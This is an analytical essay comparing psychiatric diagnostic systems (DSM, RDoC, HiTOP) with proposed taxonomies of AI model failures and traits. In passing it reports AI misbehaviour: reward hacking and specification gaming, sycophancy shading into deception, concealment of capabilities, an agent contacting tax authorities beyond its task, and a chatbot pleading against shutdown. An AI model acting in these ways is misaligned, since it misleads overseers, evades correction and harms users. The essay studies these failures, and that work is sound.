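The first two editions of the DSM used short descriptions, often including a cause, instead of checklists. The 1968 edition described depressive neurosis as an excessive depression due to an internal conflict or to an identifiable event such as a loss. A psychoanalyst might find an internal conflict where a colleague found none, and so give the same patient a different diagnosis. Researchers who compared hospitals in New York and London around that time found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia much more readily than British ones.

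Robert Spitzer led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, published in 1980. It gave explicit criteria that two clinicians could check separately, and it left causes out of most definitions because psychiatrists didn't know them or couldn't agree on them. In *Model Medicine*, a proposal for a medical science of AI models, Jeong (2026) describes agreement between clinicians as the purpose of these definitions. Leaving causes out also let a psychoanalyst and a brain researcher use the same label while they argued about what caused the condition. But a diagnosis that omits the cause often gives little guidance on what to repair.

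### 227 ways to be depressed

The rule of five symptoms out of nine allows a lot of variety. The number of ways to choose at least five of nine symptoms is:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The terms count the sets of five, six, seven, eight and nine symptoms. Some of these sets contain neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, so they don't qualify. They draw only on the other seven symptoms, and there are:

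21 + 7 + 1 = 29

That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations that all receive the diagnosis of major depression.

Two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. One might have depressed mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and tiredness, while the other has tiredness, loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Any two patients must share at least one symptom, because each has at least five of the nine. But even a shared symptom can take opposite forms, since "disturbed sleep" covers both insomnia and sleeping too much.

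This variety wouldn't matter if a single process produced all 227 combinations, as one infection can cause different symptoms in different people. But if several processes produce them, a drug trial will mix people the drug could help with people it couldn't, and the average result will describe neither group well.

### Signs of strain, and what categories are good for

Many patients qualify for more than one diagnosis, which psychiatrists call comorbidity. This happens partly because diagnoses share symptoms. Tiredness, poor concentration and disturbed sleep count towards both major depression and generalized anxiety disorder. The anxiety diagnosis requires three of six symptoms, along with excessive worry for at least six months. A depressed person with those three symptoms who also worries a great deal is close to a second diagnosis, unless the psychiatrist decides that the depression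 explains the worry. The labels don't show whether the patient has two illnesses, one that led to the other, or one illness that the manual divides in two.

Other patients are clearly unwell but fit no category. Earlier editions of the DSM gave them a residual diagnosis, "not otherwise specified". Under the 1994 edition, this was the most common diagnosis at many eating disorder clinics, which suggests that the named categories missed much of what clinicians saw. The 2013 edition listed binge eating as a separate disorder and split the residual diagnosis into "other specified" and "unspecified". These changes reduced the problem for eating disorders, but a residual heading was still needed.

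Categories remain in use despite these problems because many decisions are yes-or-no. Doctors must decide whether to prescribe a drug, insurers whether to pay, and researchers whom to admit to a trial. Health services also need to count cases, and a short label tells a colleague a good deal. None of these uses requires a natural boundary between the sick and the healthy, and the DSM's 1994 edition states that it does not assume its categories have absolute boundaries. A checklist can be a useful convention as long as its users remember that somebody chose the cut-off.

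### The 2018 proposal for a DSM of machines

In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder. They expected advanced systems to become too complex for formal analysis, and noted that people study the complex human mind at several levels, including psychiatry. Their main examples came from reinforcement learning. An agent that wireheads, meaning that it tampers with its own reward signal, could be said to have an addiction or a delusion. An agent that received extremely negative rewards might develop something like depression or post-traumatic stress.

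Behzadan and colleagues wanted researchers to compile counterparts to the DSM, cataloguing experimentally verified disorders with criteria that both people and machines could read. They also proposed treating agents by retraining them in controlled situations, which would correspond to behavioural therapy, or by adjusting their rewards from outside, which would correspond to medication.

Their account of disorder used four signs of abnormality: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction and danger. All but distress apply to software fairly easily. Distress applies only if the system can suffer, yet psychiatrists often rely on it to decide whether an unusual person is ill. Later AI manuals have had to replace it, usually with harm to users or failure at a task.

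### Psychopathia Machinalis

*Psychopathia Machinalis*, by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, is the fullest catalogue of this kind so far. They define a "synthetic pathology" as a persistent and maladaptive departure from normal or intended operation that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment. Their baseline is a healthy system that reliably follows its intended goals and ethical constraints. They sort their 32 disorders into seven "axes".

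| Axis | Disorders | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 5 | Knowing | Synthetic Confabulation: plausible falsehoods, stated with confidence |
| Cognitive | 7 | Reasoning | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: needless loops of reasoning |
| Alignment | 2 | Keeping to human intentions | Parasitic Hyperempathy: the user's comfort comes before accuracy |
| Ontological | 7 | Self-description | Hallucination of Origin: an invented life story |
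| Tool and Interface | 2 | Acting through tools | Covert Capability Concealment: hiding an ability |
| Memetic | 3 | Resisting harmful ideas | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: a chatbot and a user build up a shared delusion |
| Revaluation | 6 | Holding to original values | Terminal Value Rebinding: a goal keeps its name but changes its meaning |

These axes are groups, although the word "axis" suggests a scale. A model can't score 60 on the epistemic axis. The usage has a precedent in the third and fourth editions of the DSM, under which clinicians assessed each patient on five axes. The first three were also groups, which included personality disorders and medical conditions, while the last was a scale for how well the person was functioning.

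Watson and Hessami made the list in four stages. They took known failures such as hallucination and reward hacking from the research literature, then looked for recurring patterns in public accounts of strange AI behaviour, including technical reports, journalism and Reddit posts. They arranged the results by analogy with human disorders. Finally, they revised the entries and kept those that were persistent, impaired the system and had a plausible cause specific to AI. They didn't measure how often each pattern occurs or whether the behaviours in an entry tend to appear together.

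The evidence for individual entries is uneven. Synthetic Confabulation rests on a well-documented case in which a lawyer relied on citations that ChatGPT had invented. Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete, has the gravest description of any entry and is listed as irreversible in the table of causes and outcomes. Its example is a blog report about a software agent that was doing tax research, decided to inform the tax authorities of its findings, and tried to do so through outdated interfaces.

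The catalogue's definition excludes "isolated errors or simple bugs". Yet the catalogue uses ChatGPT's caching bug as an example of Cross-Session Context Shunting, and its table of causes gives an "implementation bug" as the cause of that disorder. Watson and Hessami also included the bug in a trial of their labels. Volunteers read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose among three disorders for each. Another description concerned Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. The volunteers could choose finding false patterns, spiralling into chaotic output or pursuing the opposite of one's goals, but not "software fault". A third described an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, which isn't the behaviour of an AI system.

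A diagnosis of Cross-Session Context Shunting describes what users saw, but somebody would still have had to look for the flaw in the code. It also groups the bug with invented citations as a failure of knowing, although the language model played no part in the leak.

### Jeong's syndromes and case reports

Jihoon Jeong, a physician in a department of electrical engineering and computer science, follows the DSM's format more closely. *Model Medicine* describes five syndromes, each with required features, supporting features, exclusions, a requirement of measurable impairment, and notes on severity and on similar conditions. One of these categories, the Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder, contains a scale that runs from mild agreement to active deception.

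Jeong also adapts the DSM's criteria for personality disorders to decide when a trait becomes a disorder. The pattern must appear in diverse contexts, resist adjustment when the situation changes, impair performance, and harm users, systems or other agents. If a pattern doesn't meet all four conditions, the model is only noted as vulnerable. GPT-4o's flattery would probably qualify as a disorder, although the second condition is debatable. If OpenAI's edit to the system prompt had removed the flattery completely, one could have called the pattern adjustable, even though users had already encountered it.

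Jeong arrived at the rule after a misdiagnosis. In a simulation where agents had to survive on limited resources, the small language model Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time with one assigned persona and 15% with another. Jeong first called this a disorder, then reclassified it as a trait because the result came from a stress test and nobody had seen the problem in ordinary use. The correction seems sensible, but *Model Medicine* still gives Mistral as the defining case of its leading syndrome, a conflict between a model's instructions and its own tendencies. Its example of another syndrome, excessive rigidity, is Anthropic's Claude Haiku, whose rigidity Jeong considers functional. Two of the five syndromes are therefore illustrated by cases that don't count as disorders under the rule.

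*M-CARE*, the companion paper, applies the approach to 20 cases. Jeong calls a model's weights its "core" and its instructions and surroundings its "shell", and sorts the cases into five groups by mechanism:

- Seven cases involve side effects of training on human ratings. GPT-4o's flattery is one.
- In four cases, instructions override the model's own tendencies.
- Two cases concern context and memory.
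- Three concern differences in how far a model's identity and behaviour can change.
- Five are stress tests, lessons about method and boundary cases, including the chess game.

These add up to 21 because one case, Shell Rigidity Syndrome, belongs to two groups. In that case, an agent followed its instructions too literally. It had learned to do so in training, and the instructions also suppressed its better judgement. Jeong allows a case to belong to two groups and compares this to comorbidity. The last group differs from the others because its members share no mechanism. It works much like a "not otherwise specified" category and holds a quarter of the cases.

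Each report also assesses the case on four axes (the core, the shell, the fit between them, and the context), which Jeong modelled on the axes of DSM-III. They require an investigator to check the system prompt before attributing a failure to the weights, which is useful even to someone who rejects the five groups.

The reports grade their evidence on four levels. Eight cases are at the lowest level because they rely on what a single agent, Hazel_OC, reported about itself on a social platform for AI agents. Another eleven come from partly controlled observations or published sources. Only one rests on a controlled experiment, and no outside group has replicated any of the cases. Jeong concedes that several of Hazel_OC's conditions could be parts of one complex profile, the same doubt that comorbidity raises about human diagnoses.

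In the controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. With no special instructions, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Jeong then told one copy to be aggressive and win, and the other to be careful and never lose, and cooperation fell to about 20%. This is good evidence that instructions can reverse a model's usual behaviour, but it is less clearly evidence of a disorder, because the copies did more or less what they were told. An investigator who works upwards from the prompt would blame the instructions.

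Some cases in *M-CARE* come in opposite pairs. Mistral changes drastically with its persona, while Haiku hardly changes at all. One set of agent instructions was too rigid, while another drifted as the agent rewrote it to please an audience. Jeong comments that such pairs suggest extremes of continuous dimensions rather than separate diseases. If so, the categories in *M-CARE* name the ends of scales that nobody has yet defined.

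### A taxonomy built from transcripts

Watson and Hessami began with known failures and a psychiatric template. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead began with transcripts from systems in which several language models take different roles and exchange messages, for example one that writes code and another that checks it. From 150 transcripts, they developed 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They then applied this taxonomy, called MAST, to 1,642 transcripts. They count a system as failing if it doesn't achieve the objectives of its task.

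The names, such as "step repetition" and "premature termination", are plain and don't suggest hidden causes. Other researchers have been able to apply them to new systems and find where they don't work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how often each type of failure appeared in the successful and failed runs of several AI investigators. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Step repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Repeating a step may be part of exploring a problem. An impairment requirement like the DSM's would stop people from recording such harmless repetition as a failure.

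Some failures don't fit MAST's categories either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three observed failures with MAST's list. Two fitted, but the third didn't match any single entry, because agents that were supposed to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint.

A list built from cases also depends on which cases its makers saw. The agents in the systems behind MAST shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, and finds that some MAST failures, such as loss of the shared conversation history, can't arise among them. These agents can also fail in ways that MAST doesn't list, such as never discovering what another agent can do. Medical categories are more stable, because human anatomy changes much more slowly than the design of AI systems.

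*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 17 broader ones, then tests how many of the types appear in smaller random samples. Samples of 50 runs contained every broad type but only 81% of the detailed ones. Samples of 500 contained 95% of the detailed types, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Sycophancy was among the types that took the most runs to find.

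A short calculation shows why 20 cases are too few for a complete list. If 5% of failures are of a certain type, the chance that 20 random cases include none of them is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of failures is 82%, and it falls to 22% with 150 cases. But more cases won't show that the categories are right, because the sampling test only measures how soon predefined types turn up, not whether a different set would have been better.

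### Sorting by symptom or by cause

Watson and Hessami classify by behaviour, though they list likely causes for each disorder. Jeong classifies by cause and defends the choice with an example from the history of medicine. The seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by whether they came and went or stayed constant. Malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart can all cause fevers that come and go, but they need different treatments. Medicine improved as doctors learned to classify diseases by what had gone wrong in the body.

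The argument is sound when doctors know the cause. The editors of DSM-III turned to symptoms because psychiatrists mostly didn't, and the causes of many AI failures are also unknown. Five of Jeong's seven cases of side effects from training come from one agent, Hazel_OC. It reported receiving 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and asking no clarifying questions, and it got only 54% of the instructions right. Its explanation was that training on human ratings penalises showing uncertainty. This may be correct, but a language model's account of its own training is weak evidence. A classification built on such accounts could repeat the mistake of the early DSM editions, which put a favoured theory into the definitions of disorders.

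Jeong's experiments also show that a plausible causal explanation can turn out to be incomplete. Training on human ratings seemed to explain why the two Haiku copies cooperated. But of three small models from other developers, two cooperated in every round, while two copies of the third, Llama 3.1 8B, both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. Jeong concluded that the sources of cooperation remain unclear. If failures are classified by cause, each such discovery can move a case to a different group, which makes counts from earlier and later years no longer comparable.

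Knowing the cause doesn't always determine the repair, either. Jeong expects changing the instructions to give at most temporary relief when the problem lies in the weights. Yet the remedy for Hazel_OC's failure to ask questions was a written rule about when to ask, and the agent then reported no rework in a ten-day trial. Someone who had classified the failure as a training problem and waited for a new model would have missed this simple fix.

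It seems safer to file failures in a register by what people observed and to record the suspected cause, with the evidence for it, in a separate field. An invented citation then stays under the same heading even if investigators later trace it to bad data rather than the system prompt. The cause field can be precise when engineers find the fault, as they did with the caching bug. For GPT-4o, the field could list the new reward signal as the likely cause and be updated if OpenAI published evidence against it.

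### What a psychiatric name adds to "reward hacking"

A good test of the vocabulary is an agent that OpenAI described in 2016. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, it learned to circle three buoys forever, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Engineers call this reward hacking. From the term, they know to compare the reward with what they wanted, and they can guess that a better reward would help.

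Watson and Hessami offered their volunteers three diagnoses for the boat: excessive niceness, invention of new goals, and Inverse Reward Internalization, which they summarise as systematically pursuing the opposite of one's goals. None of them fits. The boat pursued the goal that its reward defined, so "inverse" describes the relation between its behaviour and the designers' wishes, and it could lead an engineer to look for a reversed sign in the code. Elsewhere Watson and Hessami treat reward hacking as a possible cause of a different disorder, Terminal Value Rebinding. The chess game is also hard to classify, because OpenAI's o3 didn't change the meaning of "win" over time or secretly try to lose. Jeong kept the engineers' name for it, specification gaming, and added a comparison with autoimmune disease, in which the immune system works but attacks the wrong target. The comparison doesn't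 suggest a new repair.

Psychiatric names are more useful where engineers have no short term of their own. Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome describes an interaction between a chatbot and a user. Watson and Hessami's example is a man whose chatbot encouraged his plan to assassinate a head of state. An investigator who looked only at single outputs might overlook the problem, because each reply may look like ordinary agreement even when the whole conversation is dangerous. The name directs attention to the whole conversation, though "mutual reinforcement of a delusion" would do so too, without implying that the software is deluded.

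A diagnosis is useful if it predicts which other failures will accompany the first, how the condition will develop, or which repair will work. Watson and Hessami list expected outcomes and match disorders to analogues of psychotherapy. Their analogue of cognitive behavioural therapy is to spot contradictions in a model's reasoning and fine-tune the model on corrected versions. That may work well, but developers could do it without the diagnosis, and nobody has yet shown that models with a given disorder respond better to its matched therapy than to another.

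### When a machine's state corresponds to a human one

Watson and Hessami stress that their terms are analogies, as does Jeong. Other researchers go further and use language models to study human disorders. Schulz and Scheuber ask what evidence would justify this use, and their answer also shows how much an AI manual can borrow from psychiatry.

Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire about anxiety, and it scored in the range for little or no anxiety. After it read an account of a traumatic event, such as a military ambush, it scored in the range for high anxiety. A relaxation text then brought the score partly down. GPT-4's training text includes psychology textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma, so it could have given the answers a shaken person would be likely to give without being in any comparable state.

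Schulz and Scheuber set three requirements. Researchers must show that the experience caused a change, ideally by comparing the model with an identical copy that didn't have the experience. They must rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, especially extrapolation from the training text. The results must also match one theory of the human process and contradict rival theories.

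To test for extrapolation from text, they asked models from other developers to predict how a person would score after each text. Three such models predicted the rise and fall in scores in the anxiety experiment, and roughly how large each was. The experiment therefore can't distinguish extrapolation from an anxiety-like state in GPT-4, since both would produce the same scores. To check for a state that training has put into the weights, the researchers propose describing that training to a copy of the model that hasn't had it and seeing whether the description alone produces the same behaviour.

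The requirement about rival theories comes from animal research. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory is that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that an animal with some control learns to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour, so the resemblance between passive animals and depressed people couldn't show which was right. Amat and colleagues distinguished between the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could end their shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second theory predicted.

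Schulz and Scheuber then examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, including a preprint of their own. Most compared the machine with an identical copy. No study of a machine trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from that text as an explanation for the results. That explanation couldn't apply to nine of the 43 studies, mainly because their agents had never learned from text. Three studies compared rival psychiatric theories, but none was conclusive.

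This standard applies to claims about people, so a catalogue of AI failures doesn't have to meet it. A developer can record that a chatbot begged users not to shut it down without knowing whether anything in the chatbot resembles fear. But the name of a category can mislead if it makes someone expect more than the recorded behaviour. Watson and Hessami file such pleas under Existential Anxiety and predict that the condition worsens with self-awareness. A chatbot might make the same pleas because it was trained on novels about frightened robots, and then the prediction would have no basis.

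Whatever one thinks about machine minds, an AI manual would be better if it distinguished, as the paper does, between conditions that outlast their trigger and those that don't. The rule for drug-induced psychosis makes a similar distinction. Investigators can test for this by starting a new conversation without carrying anything over, including any memory file that the system would normally read. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on text in the old conversation, and if it persists, it is in the weights. The two Haiku copies stopped playing competitively when Jeong left out the instructions, whereas GPT-4o's flattery returned in one new conversation after another.

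## Classifying by dimension, RDoC, HiTOP and trait scales for AI models

Patients can meet the DSM's criteria for depression with 227 different combinations of symptoms. *Dueling Diagnoses*, from the Association for Psychological Science, puts the number for post-traumatic stress disorder at 636,120. Some of the manual's critics would rather measure patients on scales. Everyone has a position on a scale of anxiety, so nobody falls between two categories, and someone who is both anxious and depressed has two scores instead of two illnesses. Scales also keep information that a yes-or-no diagnosis loses. A study of antisocial personality disorder would leave out people whose only symptoms are deceitfulness and a lack of empathy, though those two alone can do a lot of harm.

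Somebody still has to decide what the scales should measure. RDoC started from mechanisms in the brain and body, while HiTOP started from statistics about symptoms.

### RDoC and the search for mechanisms

A few weeks before DSM-5 appeared in 2013, Thomas Insel, director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. He objected that the definitions rested on experts' interpretations of symptoms, and that symptoms alone rarely show which treatment to choose. The institute's alternative was RDoC, a framework for organising research.

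RDoC is a grid whose rows fall into six domains of functioning: responses to threatening or unpleasant situations, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, arousal and its regulation, and movement and sensation. The columns are eight "units of analysis": genes, molecules, cells, brain circuits, physiology, behaviour, self-report, and the tasks and tests researchers use. Someone studying the response to threat might record brain activity, heart rate, how quickly people back away from danger, and how fearful they say they are. The participants could have different diagnoses or none. If a mechanism worked badly in some of them, that group might need the same treatment whatever their DSM diagnoses.

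The psychiatrist Awais Aftab describes several such findings in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026). A research consortium used brain recordings, eye tracking and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three "biotypes" that cut across the usual diagnoses, and one pattern of brain activity may predict who responds to the drug clozapine. In other studies, about a quarter of depressed patients showed weak activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. These patients responded poorly to standard antidepressants but benefited from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain. Biotypes are groups, so research that starts with dimensions can still produce categories, though they may be different from the DSM's.

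The usual criticism of RDoC is that it has given clinicians little to use. Insel conceded that it might seem "divorced from clinical practice". The philosophers Kathryn Tabb and Maël Lemoine point out that patients and practitioners ultimately care about clinical outcomes, even if symptoms identify diseases poorly. In the August 2026 Nautilus article *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry*, a former member of the committee planning the next DSM wrote that Alzheimer's disease was still the only psychiatric condition with scientifically valid biomarkers, meaning measurable biological signs of disease.

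RDoC's defenders can fairly reply that it was meant for researchers. Psychiatric News' *Lieberman, Insel Issue Joint Statement* (2013) quotes Insel and Jeffrey Lieberman of the American Psychiatric Association calling the DSM and RDoC "complementary, not competing". On their account, doctors would go on using the DSM while researchers looked for something better. That was a reasonable plan in 2013, but doctors are still waiting thirteen years later, which is some evidence of how hard it is to start from mechanisms.

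### HiTOP and the statistics of symptoms

Forty psychologists and psychiatrists began work on HiTOP in 2015. They grouped symptoms that tend to occur in the same people, then combined those groups into broader ones, without waiting for biological findings.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | Fear of eating, reading or working in front of others |
| Component | Performance anxiety |
| Syndrome | Social anxiety, which also includes anxiety about conversation |
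| Subfactor | Fear, which also includes phobias |
| Spectrum | Internalizing, which also includes distress and eating problems |
| General factor | The p factor, which covers all mental disorders |

The internalizing spectrum is one of six. The others are thought disorder, detachment, somatoform problems (physical symptoms such as pain) and two kinds of externalizing, one marked by antagonism and the other by poor self-control.

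The grouping relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlations by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's score on each symptom is:

symptom score = loading × factor + a part peculiar to that symptom

The loading measures how strongly the symptom depends on the factor. If all the scores have the same spread and the symptoms' peculiar parts are independent, the correlation between two symptoms equals the product of their loadings. Two symptoms with loadings of 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.36. The analyst looks for a small set of factors whose loadings nearly reproduce all the correlations in the data.

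HiTOP's hierarchy makes comorbidity easier to describe. Major depression, generalized anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder share the distress subfactor, so we would expect many people to have more than one of them. The hierarchy can also keep a common symptom from being added to the definitions of many disorders. Some researchers wanted to make negative moods a core feature of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), because many people with ADHD have them. Kasey Stanton objected that these moods accompany many disorders and are comparatively weakly associated with ADHD. Adding them to the definition would make ADHD harder to tell from depression, and doctors might prescribe stimulants to the wrong patients. HiTOP can instead include negative mood once, at a higher level of the hierarchy.

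But we can infer little about the causes of symptoms from the correlations between them. Two people can have the same distress score, one after a bereavement and the other after years of heavy drinking, and they may need different help.

### Is the p factor real?

The p factor is at the top of the hierarchy because people with one kind of mental disorder are more likely than other people to have almost any other kind. HiTOP's proponents think it represents a liability that all mental disorders share. Critics call it a statistical artefact, and a made-up example shows why this objection is serious.

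Suppose insomnia, tiredness and worry all have correlations of 0.36 with one another. A single factor with three loadings of 0.6 reproduces these correlations exactly. It is tempting to conclude that something inside people, some general vulnerability, produces all three symptoms. Now suppose there is no such thing. Each symptom has its own independent cause, and it also makes the other two a little worse:

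symptom = own cause + 0.15 × (sum of the other two symptoms)

If the three causes vary equally, the correlations are again about 0.36. A factor analysis would find the same general factor, with the same loadings, although there is no general cause in the second case. Whenever every measure correlates positively with every other, factor analysis can extract a leading factor on which they all load positively. Even a habit of answering questionnaires gloomily would contribute to such a factor.

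A shared liability would produce the same pattern, so the correlations can't settle whether the p factor is an artefact. A p score may still be useful as a summary, just as a consumer price index summarises overall price changes without itself causing the price of bread to rise.

### Symptoms that cause one another

The second half of the example illustrates network theory, according to which symptoms needn't have a common cause. An episode of disorder begins when enough connected symptoms arise and last long enough to disrupt someone's life. The person recovers when the symptoms ease or the connections between them break.

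In 2016 Eiko Fried and colleagues looked at the connections among 28 symptoms in 3,463 depressed patients. Irritability, anxiety, pain and other symptoms missing from the DSM's list had connections as strong as those of the official ones, so a different list might have served equally well. If depression were like measles, one would expect the official symptoms to be more closely connected, as fever and rash are to each other than to an unrelated complaint such as toothache.

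Clinicians could also use the theory to choose which symptoms to treat. Among survivors of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Richard McNally and colleagues found that poor sleep was central to the network of post-traumatic symptoms, although few people think of it as a core feature of the disorder. Perhaps poor sleep left survivors less able to control their emotions and attention. If so, treating it could ease the other symptoms too.

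That condition is hard to establish. Most symptom networks come from correlations, and as the three-symptom example shows, the same correlations are compatible with a common cause. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change one symptom and see what happens to the rest. Improving sleep should relieve the other symptoms if insomnia was causing them, but not if it was only a sign of some deeper illness. Even then the result can be ambiguous, because a sleeping pill may affect mood directly.

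### Some conditions may be diseases and others dimensions

Ghaemi and Ruffalo, who both teach psychiatry, argue in *Categories vs Dimensions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that conditions need not all be classified the same way. They blame the DSM's problems on weak science rather than its use of categories. Blood pressure and cholesterol are dimensional, while Tay-Sachs disease and Down syndrome are categorical, and nobody decided this by preferring one philosophy of classification. They see schizophrenia and bipolar disorder as diseases and most personality disorders as dimensions, but would keep borderline and antisocial personality disorder as categories.

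Ghaemi and Ruffalo's best argument is against what they call the overlap fallacy, in which critics of categories, as they often do, infer that two diagnoses lie on one scale because they share symptoms or genes. Stomach ulcers and heart disease can both cause chest pain, but no doctor concludes that they are a single condition. Ghaemi and Ruffalo would look at how much overlaps. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share about a third of their associated genes and differ in the other two-thirds, so on this view they are separate diseases without a sharp boundary. Variation in severity doesn't count against a category either, since people with Down syndrome also vary in how severely they are affected.

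This is right but limited, because it conflates whether schizophrenia differs from bipolar disorder with whether either has a natural boundary with health. Coronary artery disease is distinct from ulcers, yet Ghaemi and Ruffalo themselves list its severity among medicine's dimensions. Their appeal to genetics is also weaker than it looks, because a trait can be highly heritable and still be a matter of degree, as height is. An extra chromosome causes Down syndrome, whereas thousands of genetic variants each add slightly to the risk of schizophrenia. Aftab reports that people in the top tenth of genetic risk scores have only 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis.

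Ghaemi and Ruffalo's complaint that HiTOP relies almost entirely on how symptoms vary together is more persuasive. They want evidence from the course of an illness, genetics and biomarkers to count too. They also accuse dimensional systems of assuming in advance that disorders are dimensional. That seems unfair to HiTOP, whose consortium says it would add discrete categories if researchers found them and replicated the result.

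### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association has begun to move towards a mixture of categories and dimensions. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposal with four parts: a patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and features such as anxiety that occur across many conditions. A clinician who knew little about a new patient could record a broad diagnosis such as "psychosis" and make it more specific later, with a rating of severity. The committee would keep categories because, it says, clinical decisions involve "categorical choices among a set of finite options".

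The manual may also change its name, replacing "Statistical" with "Scientific", though in May Psychiatric News (2026) wrote as though this were settled. According to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the association plans to replace the book with an online "living document", but had no strict timetable when the proposals came out.

Aftab welcomes much of this but thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped. He would put HiTOP in the appendix, and he calls the lack of a section for personality traits an "inexcusable oversight". A July 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times argues that the committee skipped the question of whether the diagnoses are real, which should be asked before considering categories and dimensions.

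### What counts as a dimension in an AI model

Aftab borrows a useful distinction from Hopwood and colleagues (2023) between weaker and stronger senses of "dimension". In the weakest sense, a dimension is any number that varies by degree, such as the guessing rates that Artificial Analysis publishes or the share of test conversations in which a chatbot praises bad work. A stronger sense requires the items behind the number to correlate, so that models which praise bad work also tend to abandon correct answers under pressure. The strongest sense also requires the scale to measure something distinguishable from what neighbouring scales measure. A flattery score that rose and fell with the length of a model's replies would fail that requirement, however precise it was.

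Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for dimensions in the demanding senses. They started from a large set of observations, much as HiTOP's researchers would, collecting 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysing a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They derived 318 features by having another language model label what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or analysing, and by measuring the agent's style with a standard word-counting program.

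The researchers first adjusted for the task and for the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. Then they filtered the features with three tests. A feature had to give similar results in two random halves of a model's runs on the same task, which left 179. It had to rank models in a roughly similar order on different tasks, which left 118. Finally, at least a tenth of its remaining variation had to be between models rather than between runs of the same model, which left 79.

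Factor analysis reduced these to six traits. Two concern actions. "Planful" agents say what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate" agents spend much of each step analysing what they have just observed. The other four, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", concern language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Planful models also succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38), but newer models tend to be more planful, so the correlation may reflect other improvements in those models.

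The trait names can be misleading, since a "responsible" model in this study is one that writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", and such a model could still delete somebody's files. More importantly, the method can't detect a failure that all models share. If every model invented citations equally often, the last filter would remove that feature. The scores are also relative to the other models in the sample. This makes them useful for choosing between agents, but a low score is a dysfunction only if it interferes with what the agent is for.

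### Questionnaires for language models

For years, researchers have given models human personality tests, usually for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Asking models about themselves takes less effort than observing their work, but Zhao and colleagues found that the answers were almost unrelated to how agents worked. The correlation between self-reported extraversion and the energetic trait, for example, was 0.07.

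This could be the fault of the human questionnaires, which were not designed to ask about needless refusals or unwanted disclaimers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested that explanation by writing 300 items about things language models do. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 items that asked for direct ratings produced five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The traits did very well on the usual internal checks. Answers to the items for each trait were consistent with one another, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data.

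Contreras then compared the self-reports with behaviour. The models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. On the same five traits, 151 people rated a sample of the replies and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Language-model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
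| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The figures are correlations across the 25 models. The row for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, is the most informative. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, and their ratings agreed well with the judges', but the models' self-ratings did not predict people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average, while people rated it well above.

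Verbosity did better, and its correlation of 0.40 is stronger than it looks because the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31. That limits any correlation with them to about √0.31 ≈ 0.56. Still, self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

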